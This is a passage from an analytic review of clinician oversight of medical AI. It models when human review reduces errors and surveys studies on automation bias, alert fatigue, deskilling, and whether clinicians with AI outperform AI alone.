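| What happens in real deployments? | Advisory tools do limited damage when they fail, and systems that act alone do more | Staged rollouts are safe and reach patients who would otherwise go without care | Review turns into a formality, whatever the policy says |
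| What does the law demand? | A clinician's own judgment on the AI's output | A responsible party, which could be a licensed AI's developer | A human to hold responsible, even one with little control over the AI |

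## Whether clinicians catch the AI's mistakes

The three quantities from the previous section also show how many errors still reach patients after a clinician's review. They are the AI's error rate (*e*), the share of its errors that the clinician corrects (*c*) and the share of its correct outputs that the clinician wrongly overturns (*f*):

error rate after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

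Review helps only if this is lower than *e*, which happens when:

*e* > *f* / (*c* + *f*)

Suppose, for illustration, that a clinician corrects half of the AI's errors and overturns 3% of its correct outputs. Review then reduces errors only if the AI's error rate is above about 5.7%. It would cut a 10% error rate to 7.7% but raise a 3% rate to 4.4%.

This calculation counts every error equally, although a fatal dose does more harm than a poor choice of ointment. Let *s* be the average harm of the errors that review removes, divided by the average harm of those it adds. Review then reduces harm when *e* is above *f* / (*sc* + *f*). If the removed errors are five times as harmful as the added ones, the break-even point falls from 5.7% to 1.2%, and review reduces harm even with a very good AI. If they are only a fifth as harmful, the break-even point rises to 23%. That could happen if clinicians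 notice clumsy, trivial errors and miss plausible, dangerous ones.

The clinician may also catch fewer errors as the AI improves. Suppose the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, and the clinician relaxes and catches a quarter of the errors instead of half, while still wrongly overriding 3% of the AI's correct suggestions. The error rate after review falls only from 7.7% to 6.6%, which is worse than the AI's own 5%.

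### Wrong advice about scans

The clearest estimates of *c* and *f* come from mammography. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The AI was actually simulated, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

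When the AI's suggestion was right, about four in five of the radiologists' ratings were correct, regardless of experience. When it was wrong, the share fell to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists and 45.5% for very experienced ones. These lower figures estimate *c*, the share of AI errors that radiologists catch. The share of wrong ratings after a right suggestion gives *f*, the rate at which radiologists spoil correct outputs.

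| Readers | Errors corrected (*c*) | Correct outputs overturned (*f*) | Break-even AI error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 51% |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 43% |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 28% |

The measured *f* is probably too high, because grading a mammogram is partly a matter of judgment and a reader who chooses a neighboring grade has not necessarily harmed anyone. With that *f*, even the best radiologists' review would help only if the AI were wrong in more than 28% of cases, and few hospitals would knowingly buy such a system. Sánchez also points out that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of real systems, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists at every level follow wrong advice, but it doesn't reliably show how often they do so at work.

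Experience gave more protection against the AI's mistakes in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller experiment with nine readers and 20 brain scans. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature of a blood vessel as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it. With 30 readings per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on the experts. Even so, a hospital that relies on expertise to catch errors should check whether experienced readers are reviewing scans at night.

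An AI also makes a mistake when it fails to flag something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cases the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The researchers had deliberately included unusually many AI errors, so the size of the drop may not carry over to ordinary screening.

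When an AI under Observe-and-Suggest misses a finding and flags nothing, the clinician has no suggestion to approve or reject, and a log of accepted and overridden suggestions will not record the error. The AI still influences the clinician, who may look less carefully at a scan because it is unmarked.

Some of this may have little to do with AI. In another experiment Sánchez cites, researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. A second opinion from a colleague therefore carries some of the same risk, although an AI can advise many more doctors than one colleague can.

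### Biased models and flawed chatbots

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether clinicians resist bad advice when they can see how the AI reached it. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read case descriptions, with chest X-rays, of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They did two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased model.

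Without AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3. The gain and the loss cancel out if about one output in five comes from a biased model. (This is a comparison with having no AI. The formula above compares reviewed AI with unreviewed AI.)

Half of the participants also saw explanations, which highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. The biased model still lowered their accuracy by 9.1 points, a small improvement over having no explanations that could easily have been chance. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, some of the highlights marked plainly irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This visible clue that something was wrong did not help participants much. The result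 is evidence against the idea that a hospital can make approval reliable by displaying the model's reasoning, though highlights on an image are a cruder explanation than a written argument.

Jabbour and colleagues collected their data before language models were common in medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomized trial run in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

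Physicians who received only unmodified recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received some flawed ones. The first group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. Scores were lower in the second group even though physicians did not have to look at the advice. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

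The second group's averages understate the effect of the errors, because half of that group's recommendations were sound. If these physicians did as well as the others on the three unaltered cases, they got only about 62% of the flawed cases right. That would make *c* roughly 62% and *f* roughly 9.5%, with a break-even AI error rate of about 13%. This is a crude estimate from a small trial, and it includes physicians who never opened the advice. It still suggests that these physicians reviewed the AI's advice much better than those in the mammography experiment did.

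The trial shows that a hospital cannot assume its staff will catch the AI's mistakes just because they have taken a training course. It does not show whether the training helped because, as Sánchez notes, every participant had taken the course, which left no untrained physicians for comparison.

Clinicians seem more likely to follow an AI's errors when those errors are hard to verify. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to check independently. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a pathology AI assistant that improved readers' performance overall but led them to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases. The same review cites research in which clinicians followed incorrect advice about chest X-rays even after being told the system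 was unreliable.

Time pressure also makes checking harder. The physicians in Qazi's study had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, which is more than a busy ward usually allows. A pathologist with a difficult slide and a long queue has more reason to accept the AI's suggestion and move on.

### Too many alerts, and what an override rate means

Automation bias leads clinicians to accept too much of the AI's advice, while alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing alerts after too many unhelpful ones, leads them to reject too much of it. A clinician who dismisses every alert catches all the false alarms but also overturns all the correct warnings, so *c* and *f* are both 100%.

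In the evaluation that Sánchez cites, about 88% of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts were false. A nurse who dismissed them all would be right about 88% of the time but would ignore every patient whom the model had correctly identified. The severity weight matters more than the error count here, because an unnecessary bedside check takes minutes and untreated sepsis can kill.

False alarms also take time when clinicians do read them. Software for colonoscopy draws a box on the video around anything that might be a polyp. In *Training future endoscopists*, a survey of US doctors training in gastroenterology, 53 respondents thought the software made the procedure longer, and 49 of them blamed double-checking false boxes. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, reports that the average delay measured in trials is well under a minute, but that doctors using the software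 remove 11–39% more polyps that were never going to become cancer. In these cases the doctor examined the suggestion and acted on it anyway, perhaps because removing a harmless polyp feels safer than leaving one that the software has marked.

Hospitals often use override rates to judge whether review is working. A very low rate can be a sign of automation bias, but a higher rate does not necessarily mean that clinicians are catching the AI's mistakes. In the model above, the override rate is *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*, which adds good overrides and bad ones together.

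Two hospitals can have the same override rate but very different numbers of errors. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations at each, 60 of them wrong, and doctors override 50, a rate of 5%. At the first hospital, 45 of the overrides correct an error and 5 create one, which leaves 20 errors. At the second, 10 correct an error and 40 create one, which leaves 90, more than the 60 there would have been if the doctors had accepted every recommendation.

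To find out whether doctors catch the AI's mistakes, someone has to judge a sample of the cases again without knowing what the AI or the doctor decided. The sample should include accepted recommendations as well as overridden ones, because any AI errors that doctors missed are among the accepted ones.

### Whether using AI erodes skill

Some critics of approval fear deskilling. If it happened, it would lower *c* over the years, and patients would also get worse care whenever the software is down.

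The best-known evidence for this comes from four Polish endoscopy centers that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025)
compares colonoscopies that the same doctors performed without AI before and after the software was introduced. This comparison was possible because the centers used the software only on some days. The software only marks suspected polyps on the screen, so it belongs in Observe-and-Suggest.

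Before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in 648 colonoscopies done without AI. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. The researchers left out the first 100 procedures at each center after the software arrived, to allow for a period of adjustment.

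AI may not have caused the drop of six percentage points, because much else changed in the same months. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, and the centers used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Procedures in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload could have tired the doctors or left them less time. Osmani also doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought the doctors might just have changed their habits.

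The results with the software switched on add to the doubt. Doctors then found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the original 28.4%, though that difference could be chance. The software may not have fully made up for the doctors' lower vigilance, but a simpler explanation is that patients in the second period had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but their main analysis only split age into above and below 60, and they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

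The doctors seem to have missed mainly the less dangerous adenomas. They found about six advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per 100 colonoscopies both before and after, and they found six cancers before and eight after. This makes the drop in detection less serious for patients, but not harmless, since small adenomas can grow.

Many trials of the software compare colonoscopies done with AI to colonoscopies done without it, sometimes by the same doctors in the same months. Budzyń and colleagues point out that if using AI makes doctors worse when they work without it, these trials exaggerate its benefit.

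In their letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) preferred to call the change "skill reallocation". Doctors who no longer have to watch every frame for polyps may pay more attention to exposing the whole lining of the bowel, or to deciding what to do about the polyps they find. They argued that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. To preserve those skills, they proposed regular practice with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori accepted that their study could generate a hypothesis but not settle it.

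Later studies have not confirmed the loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI, with AI, and after its removal. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI and 27.2% after its removal. Inexperienced doctors went from 31.9% before AI to 39.5% with it, then to 36.3% after its removal. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its starting rate.

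Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using the software, which would fit Osmani's idea of a change in habits. The Pedersen team's measure also ignored polyps smaller than 5 millimeters, so it could have missed a decline in finding very small adenomas.

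Two other studies are more favorable to AI. Okumura and colleagues report in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that doctors with high detection rates kept up their performance in procedures without AI, and may have learned from the AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies, but they studied only six doctors. Overall, experts seem unlikely to lose their skills quickly. The doctors most at risk are those who use AI throughout their training and then work with it for a decade, and nobody has yet followed such a group.

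### Remedies

A popular suggestion is to have clinicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), with 70 US physicians and up to six written cases each. In one group, physicians worked through the case first, then pasted their answers into a specially instructed version of GPT-4 and could revise them. In the other, the AI gave its opinion first. Both groups could see a summary of where the physician and the AI agreed and disagreed.

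The order made little difference overall. Physicians scored 82% when they went first and 85% when the AI did, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher. However, the researchers did not plant any errors in the AI's advice. Deciding first is supposed to protect against bad advice, so a trial with mostly good advice will tend to show only the drawback that physicians hold on to their own worse answers.

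The trial showed that AI advice can make physicians' answers worse even when no one has tampered with it. Among physicians who assessed the case before seeing the AI's opinion, scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it and fell in 12.

The study also exposed a flaw in the researchers' setup. The AI saw the physician's answers before giving its own, and they influenced it even though its instructions told it to disregard them. In a sample of cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician answered first, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. A physician could easily mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. A simple fix is for the software to record the physician's answer but withhold it from the model until the model has given its own. A hospital could also use these records to see which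 suggestions changed the physician's mind, and whether for better or worse.

There is better evidence for displaying uncertainty. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, used a design similar to Qazi's. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a rating and a colored traffic light for each recommendation. The rating was the average of scores from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

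This is a promising result, and the warning takes very little of the physician's time. But the test may have made the warning look more effective than it would be in practice, because the researchers inserted the errors by hand and the other three models were unlikely to make the same ones. When a real model makes a mistake, others trained on similar text may make it too, and the light would then be green. A better test would use errors that the model had made by itself. The trial also showed the traffic light together with the benchmark figure, so its results don't establish whether the light works without the figure.

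Another option is to require clinicians to justify their decisions. Sánchez endorses a recommendation from Sokol's opinion article that clinicians record their reasons for accepting or rejecting the AI's advice, and be able to defend the decision on some ground other than that the AI gave the advice. This seems sensible, but it is an expert's recommendation rather than a trial result, and much depends on how it is implemented. Many systems ask for a reason only when the clinician overrides the AI, which makes agreeing easier and probably lowers both *c* and *f*. If both fell by half, the break-even point would not move, but review would do half as much good wherever it had been helping.

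Asking for reasons on both sides would avoid this, but clinicians would have to type more. With 60 suggestions a day, most would soon paste in a stock phrase. A hospital could ask for reasons only for high-risk decisions, or only when the clinician's first answer differed from the AI's.

### What simulated cases cannot show

Most of these experiments used written or replayed cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomized studies of language models in diagnosis likewise use fixed text. Real work differs in ways that could raise or lower *c*.

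AI errors are much rarer in practice than in these experiments. Almost a third of the suggestions in the main part of the mammography experiment were wrong, as were half of those that Qazi's second group received. Participants who saw bad advice that often had a chance to become suspicious, but a clinician who sees it once a month may have stopped checking for it. This suggests that clinicians catch a smaller share of errors in practice than the experiments imply.

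On the other hand, clinicians in practice have more information than those in the experiments. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases supplied the information a doctor would normally have to gather by talking to the patient, examining them and choosing tests. A nurse who can see that a patient looks well has a reason to doubt a sepsis alert, and no written case can reproduce that. Defenders of the default can fairly object that the experiments leave out the clinician's main advantage. The objection is weaker for radiologists reading scans or doctors clearing a queue of refill requests, who often don't see the patient.

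Evidence from real care is scarce and hard to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial with real patients. To check whether physicians were copying the chatbot's assessments, the researchers tried to classify the physicians' notes by whether the chatbot had been involved, and did little better than chance. They took this as compelling evidence against direct copying. The result is reassuring about one kind of overreliance, but it does not show what the physicians would have done with a wrong assessment.

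*After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* (Goodman and Morgan, 2026) calls for large trials that follow physicians' real decisions and their patients' outcomes. To estimate *c* to within about ten percentage points, such a trial would need roughly 100 AI errors. If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, a hospital would have to examine about 5,000 outputs to find that many, and someone other than the reviewing clinician would have to identify the errors.

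## Whether a clinician with AI outperforms AI alone

A trial of 50 US physicians in late 2023 did much to start the argument over whether a doctor adds anything to a good AI. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), the physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, while the other half had only the references. The researchers also ran GPT-4 on the cases by itself.

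GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, compared with 76% for physicians who used it and 74% for physicians who did not. The two-point difference between the physician groups could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −4 to 8).

GPT-4's lead is uncertain because it comes from three runs through six cases, and the confidence interval for its lead over physicians using only references runs from 2 to 30 percentage points. The scoring also rewarded thoroughness. Participants listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps, and graders gave points for every part. A language model will usually fill in the whole form, whereas a physician with about nine minutes per case may leave out findings that seem obvious.

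The researchers had also refined GPT-4's prompt before the trial, while the physicians wrote their own, and 8 of the 50 had never used a language model. Goh and colleagues suggested that training in prompting might help. Sánchez points out that the trial did not test this explanation or two others: that physicians stuck to their first diagnosis, and that they dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it.

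The trial was useful because it measured clinicians alone, clinicians with AI, and AI alone. Most studies leave one of these out. A study that omits AI alone can show that AI helps doctors, but not that doctors improve on the AI's performance. If it omits clinicians using AI, it can't test whether an AI that beats doctors also beats the two together.

### The average over many experiments

Experiments in medicine and other fields show a similar pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

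Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI and uses AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the pair would score about 5 points above the person alone and 3.5 points below the better of the two.

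The first result, on whether AI helps people, draws on 1,955 comparisons. The second, on whether adding a person improves on the AI alone, draws on only 171, because fewer than one comparison in ten included a measurement of the AI alone. The experiments that tested the AI alone may also differ from the rest. The agents may have misread some papers, since the researchers checked only 30 at each stage.

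"The better of the two" is also a demanding benchmark. Researchers identify the better one after seeing the results, and picking the higher of two noisy averages slightly overstates how good it is. A hospital has to decide beforehand whether to rely on the doctor or the software. The choice of benchmark probably explains only a small part of the shortfall, though, because the size of the shortfall depends heavily on whether the person or the AI is better alone. In the 2024 analysis, the pair beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better.

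In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people with an AI did worse than the AI alone on one task and better on another, although the interface and the AI's accuracy were the same in both. When participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. When they classified pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%.

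Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The percentages allow a rough check if we assume that people's errors were independent of the AI's. On that assumption, when only the person or only the AI was right, people ended up with the right answer in about 86% of the bird cases and about 60% of the hotel reviews. For those hotel reviews, they would have done better by always siding with the AI, which was right 69% of the time.

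### Why a pair can lose to its better member

Whether a clinician with AI outperforms AI alone depends on the cases where the clinician and the AI disagree. Let *r* be the share of cases where both would be right on their own, *a* the share where only the AI would be right, and *b* the share where only the clinician would be right. The AI alone has an accuracy of *r* + *a*, and the clinician alone has an accuracy of *r* + *b*.

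Now let the clinician see the AI's answer and make the final decision. Suppose they accept the AI's answer in a fraction *t* of the cases where only the AI is right, and keep their own in a fraction *k* of the cases where only they are right. If they never change an answer that both agree on, and never find a right answer that both had missed, then:

accuracy of the pair = *r* + *ta* + *kb*

The pair beats AI alone when:

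*kb* > (1 − *t*)*a*

The left side is the errors the clinician corrects, and the right side is the errors the clinician adds. This is the same test as the break-even condition for review in the previous section, but it separates the clinician's judgment (*t* and *k*) from how often the clinician and the AI could each correct the other (*a* and *b*).

In the invented example below, the clinician picks the right side in 70% of the disagreements where one side is right, so *t* and *k* are both 0.7.

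| Out of 100 cases | AI much better | AI and clinician equally good |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 |
| Only the AI right | 25 | 15 |
| Only the clinician right | 5 | 15 |
| Neither right | 10 | 10 |
| **AI alone** | **85** | **75** |
| **Clinician alone** | **65** | **75** |
| **Clinician with AI** | **81** | **81** |

The pair gets 81 cases right in both columns, with equally good judgment from the clinician, but it does worse than AI alone in the first column and better than either member alone in the second. A pair does better than either member when the two make different errors and the clinician can tell which of them to trust. If either condition fails, the hospital may not benefit from the extra work.

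The formula also supports part of Emanuel and colleagues' claim that doctors will make results worse by correcting an AI that is consistently better than they are. Suppose that in 100 cases, only the AI is right in 25 and only the clinician is right in one. Even a clinician who never gives up a right answer would have to accept the AI's answer in more than 96% of those 25 cases to outperform the AI alone. A clinician who second-guesses the AI will find that hard, but one who overrides it only when they have information it lacks, such as what the patient's abdomen feels like, may find it easy.

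A pair can fail when clinicians ignore good advice, which lowers *t*, or when they accept bad advice over their own right answer, which lowers *k*. A radiology experiment by Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), shows how this happens. Professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the AI's predictions did not on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists.

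Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, although both came from the same image. Suppose the chance of pneumonia is 50% before the image is read, and the radiologist and the AI each raise it to 70% because of the same faint shadow. Two independent findings of that strength would raise the probability to about 84%, but because both readings rely on one shadow, the probability should stay near 70%. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists can unlearn these mistakes, it is usually best to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI, not both. Rajpurkar and Topol's later proposal to sort cases follows the same reasoning.

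Human-AI pairs also duplicate effort. In most of the decision experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and then the person made the final choice. This duplication takes time that the clinician could spend on what the AI can't do, such as examining the patient or asking what they want, though it does not by itself make the answer worse.

### Trials that tried to get more from the pair

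The Goh trial tested only diagnosis. The same group's second trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, tested decisions about what to do next for a patient, which often have no single right answer. The trial gave 92 physicians five written cases with open-ended questions, and experts had agreed beforehand on how to score the answers. Half of the physicians had GPT-4 and conventional resources, and half had conventional resources alone.

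This time, physicians who had GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those who didn't. The trial, published in final form in 2025, also tested GPT-4 alone, which scored about the same as the physicians using it. The confidence interval for that comparison extended roughly eight points in each direction, so the trial could not have detected a moderate advantage for either. Physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case, and some of their gain may have come from the extra thought.

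Everett and colleagues ran *From Tool to Teammate*, the trial from the previous section that varied whether the physician or GPT-4 answered first, because GPT-4 had outperformed the physicians who used it. GPT-4 alone scored 90%, while the two groups of physicians who worked with it scored 82% and 85%. These differences could be due to chance. A workflow built for collaboration therefore seems to have closed much of the gap seen in the first Goh trial, but physicians working with GPT-4 still did not outperform GPT-4 alone.

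The way the AI presents its reasoning may also help clinicians decide when to trust it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* tested this on radiology cases from a medical journal's image quiz and found that the format of GPT-4's explanations affected how well physicians did. GPT-4 was only moderately accurate on these cases, so physicians had good reason to read its explanations critically. The meta-analyses disagree about whether explanations help in general. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect. In the 2026 update, people gained more from AI that gave explanations, but the update does not report that explanations helped human-AI pairs outperform the better of the two working alone.

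Giving the person and the AI different parts of the task looks more promising. In the update, pairs that divided the work this way performed better, relative to their stronger member alone, than other pairs did (*p* = 0.031). Vaccaro and colleagues call this analysis exploratory because experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in many ways. The 2024 analysis had found only three such experiments.

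Google tested a division of this kind for medical consultations in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025). A chatbot called g-AMIE interviewed the patient but was not allowed to give individual medical advice. It drafted a clinical note, a diagnosis, a treatment plan and a message to the patient for a physician to review later. In one control group, primary care physicians did the interview, and in the other, nurse practitioners and physician assistants did. Both groups worked under the same restrictions, and a physician reviewed their results too. The comparison used 60 simulated scenarios.

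Raters judged g-AMIE's diagnoses and plans more accurate and appropriate than those of either control group. After the physicians' review, its notes and messages were still better overall, and so were the decisions. It also asked about more of the warning signs of serious illness, scoring 64.2% compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the control groups, though all three scores are low given that missing a warning sign can be fatal.

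This study had no arm in which g-AMIE's plan went to the patient without review. A physician reviewed the plans in all three groups, so comparing them shows who interviews and drafts better, but not how much the reviewing physician contributed. The restrictions probably also hampered the human interviewers, especially the primary care physicians, who are used to advising patients as they talk and broke the rule against giving advice more often than g-AMIE did.

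g-AMIE goes slightly beyond Observe-and-Suggest because it questions the patient directly, but every medical decision still requires a doctor. A hospital could let it take histories without approval and keep diagnosis and treatment at the advisory tier. Physicians would no longer repeat the interview, but they would also lose the chance to notice something the chatbot did not ask about.

### AI against physicians who cannot use it

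The most striking recent results come from studies that did not test clinicians working with AI. Microsoft researchers published a study of the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) in Science on October 22, 2026. The software makes a language model act as a panel of medical experts who debate which questions to ask and which tests to order.

The benchmark that Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe in *SDBench* is harder than a written case that supplies all the facts. The system being tested gets a short summary that does not give away the diagnosis, then must ask questions and order tests one step at a time. A second program, the gatekeeper, answers from the full case report and makes up a realistic result if the report doesn't contain the test. A third program grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

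MAI-DxO solved 83% of 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). General physicians solved 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), described MAI-DxO as four times as accurate as experienced physicians. In the Science study, it was almost four times as accurate as physicians who couldn't look things up, and a little more than twice as accurate as those who could. So most of the apparent narrowing of the gap comes from letting physicians look things up, as they normally can at work.

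Even with references, each physician worked alone, whereas a hospital would call in specialists for a patient this puzzling. The study did not test teams of specialists. Published journal cases also tend to involve rare and confusing illnesses. Generalists have little practice with these, and a model trained on the medical literature has an unusually large advantage on them. On the emergency cases, which are closer to ordinary work, MAI-DxO's lead was smaller, but at 33 percentage points it was still too large to dismiss as a product of unusual cases.

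The earlier version also compared MAI-DxO with ordinary language models. Adding the simulated panel raised the models' accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points. One configuration reached 79.9% accuracy with tests costing $2,397 per case, while OpenAI's o3 model without the panel reached 78.6% with tests costing $7,850. Better workflows can therefore improve AI alone as well as a clinician with AI, so a clinician with AI who outperforms a model now may not outperform the same model once its software improves.

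Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will interact with it, and researchers will compare its assessments with those that physicians make independently. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the study will involve sorting patients by urgency in emergency waiting rooms. The study would replace the gatekeeper with real people, who forget things and misunderstand questions. As described, though, it would not test physicians who use MAI-DxO.

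An earlier Science study, from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel, compared physicians' emergency room diagnoses with those of o1-preview, a model OpenAI released in 2024. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) and Angelo's *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* (2026) both report that the model did better. Again, the study did not compare the model with physicians using it. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* tested seven language models and 30 gastroenterologists with more than ten years' experience, but none of the gastroenterologists used a model.

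An example from Michigan Public suggests why the missing arm matters. A patient with a blood clot in the lung improves and then gets worse, and the medical team suspects that the medication isn't working. The AI, which has read the records, correctly suggests instead that the patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease, may have inflamed the heart. A doctor who heard this suggestion might well see at once that it fits and order a test to confirm it. If so, *t* would be high in such cases, and a physician with the AI could do nearly as well as the AI, or better. Or the doctor might dismiss the suggestion, as some physicians in the first Goh trial may have done. A study without the middle arm cannot distinguish between these two outcomes.

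The table lists which arms the main clinical studies had.

| Study | Clinician alone | Clinician with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74%, with references | 76% | 92% |
| *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* | Yes, with references | About 6.5 points higher | About the same as the pair |
| Everett and colleagues | Not one of the two trial groups | 82% or 85% | 90% |
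| Agarwal and colleagues, chest X-rays | Yes | No better on average | Better than most of the radiologists |
| *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* | Two groups of clinicians, each with a reviewing physician | g-AMIE with a reviewing physician | No separate arm |
| MAI-DxO, very hard cases | 36% with references, 22% without | None | 83% |
| MAI-DxO, emergency cases | 47% | None | 80% |
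| Harvard and Beth Israel, emergency room | Yes | None | Better than the physicians |

### What the scores mean for an advisory default

These results give some support to a hospital choosing an advisory tool over no AI, because people with AI usually outperform people without it. There is less support for the belief that a clinician with AI will reliably outperform AI alone. None of these studies shows this on written diagnostic cases, and the models in the three-arm trials are now old.

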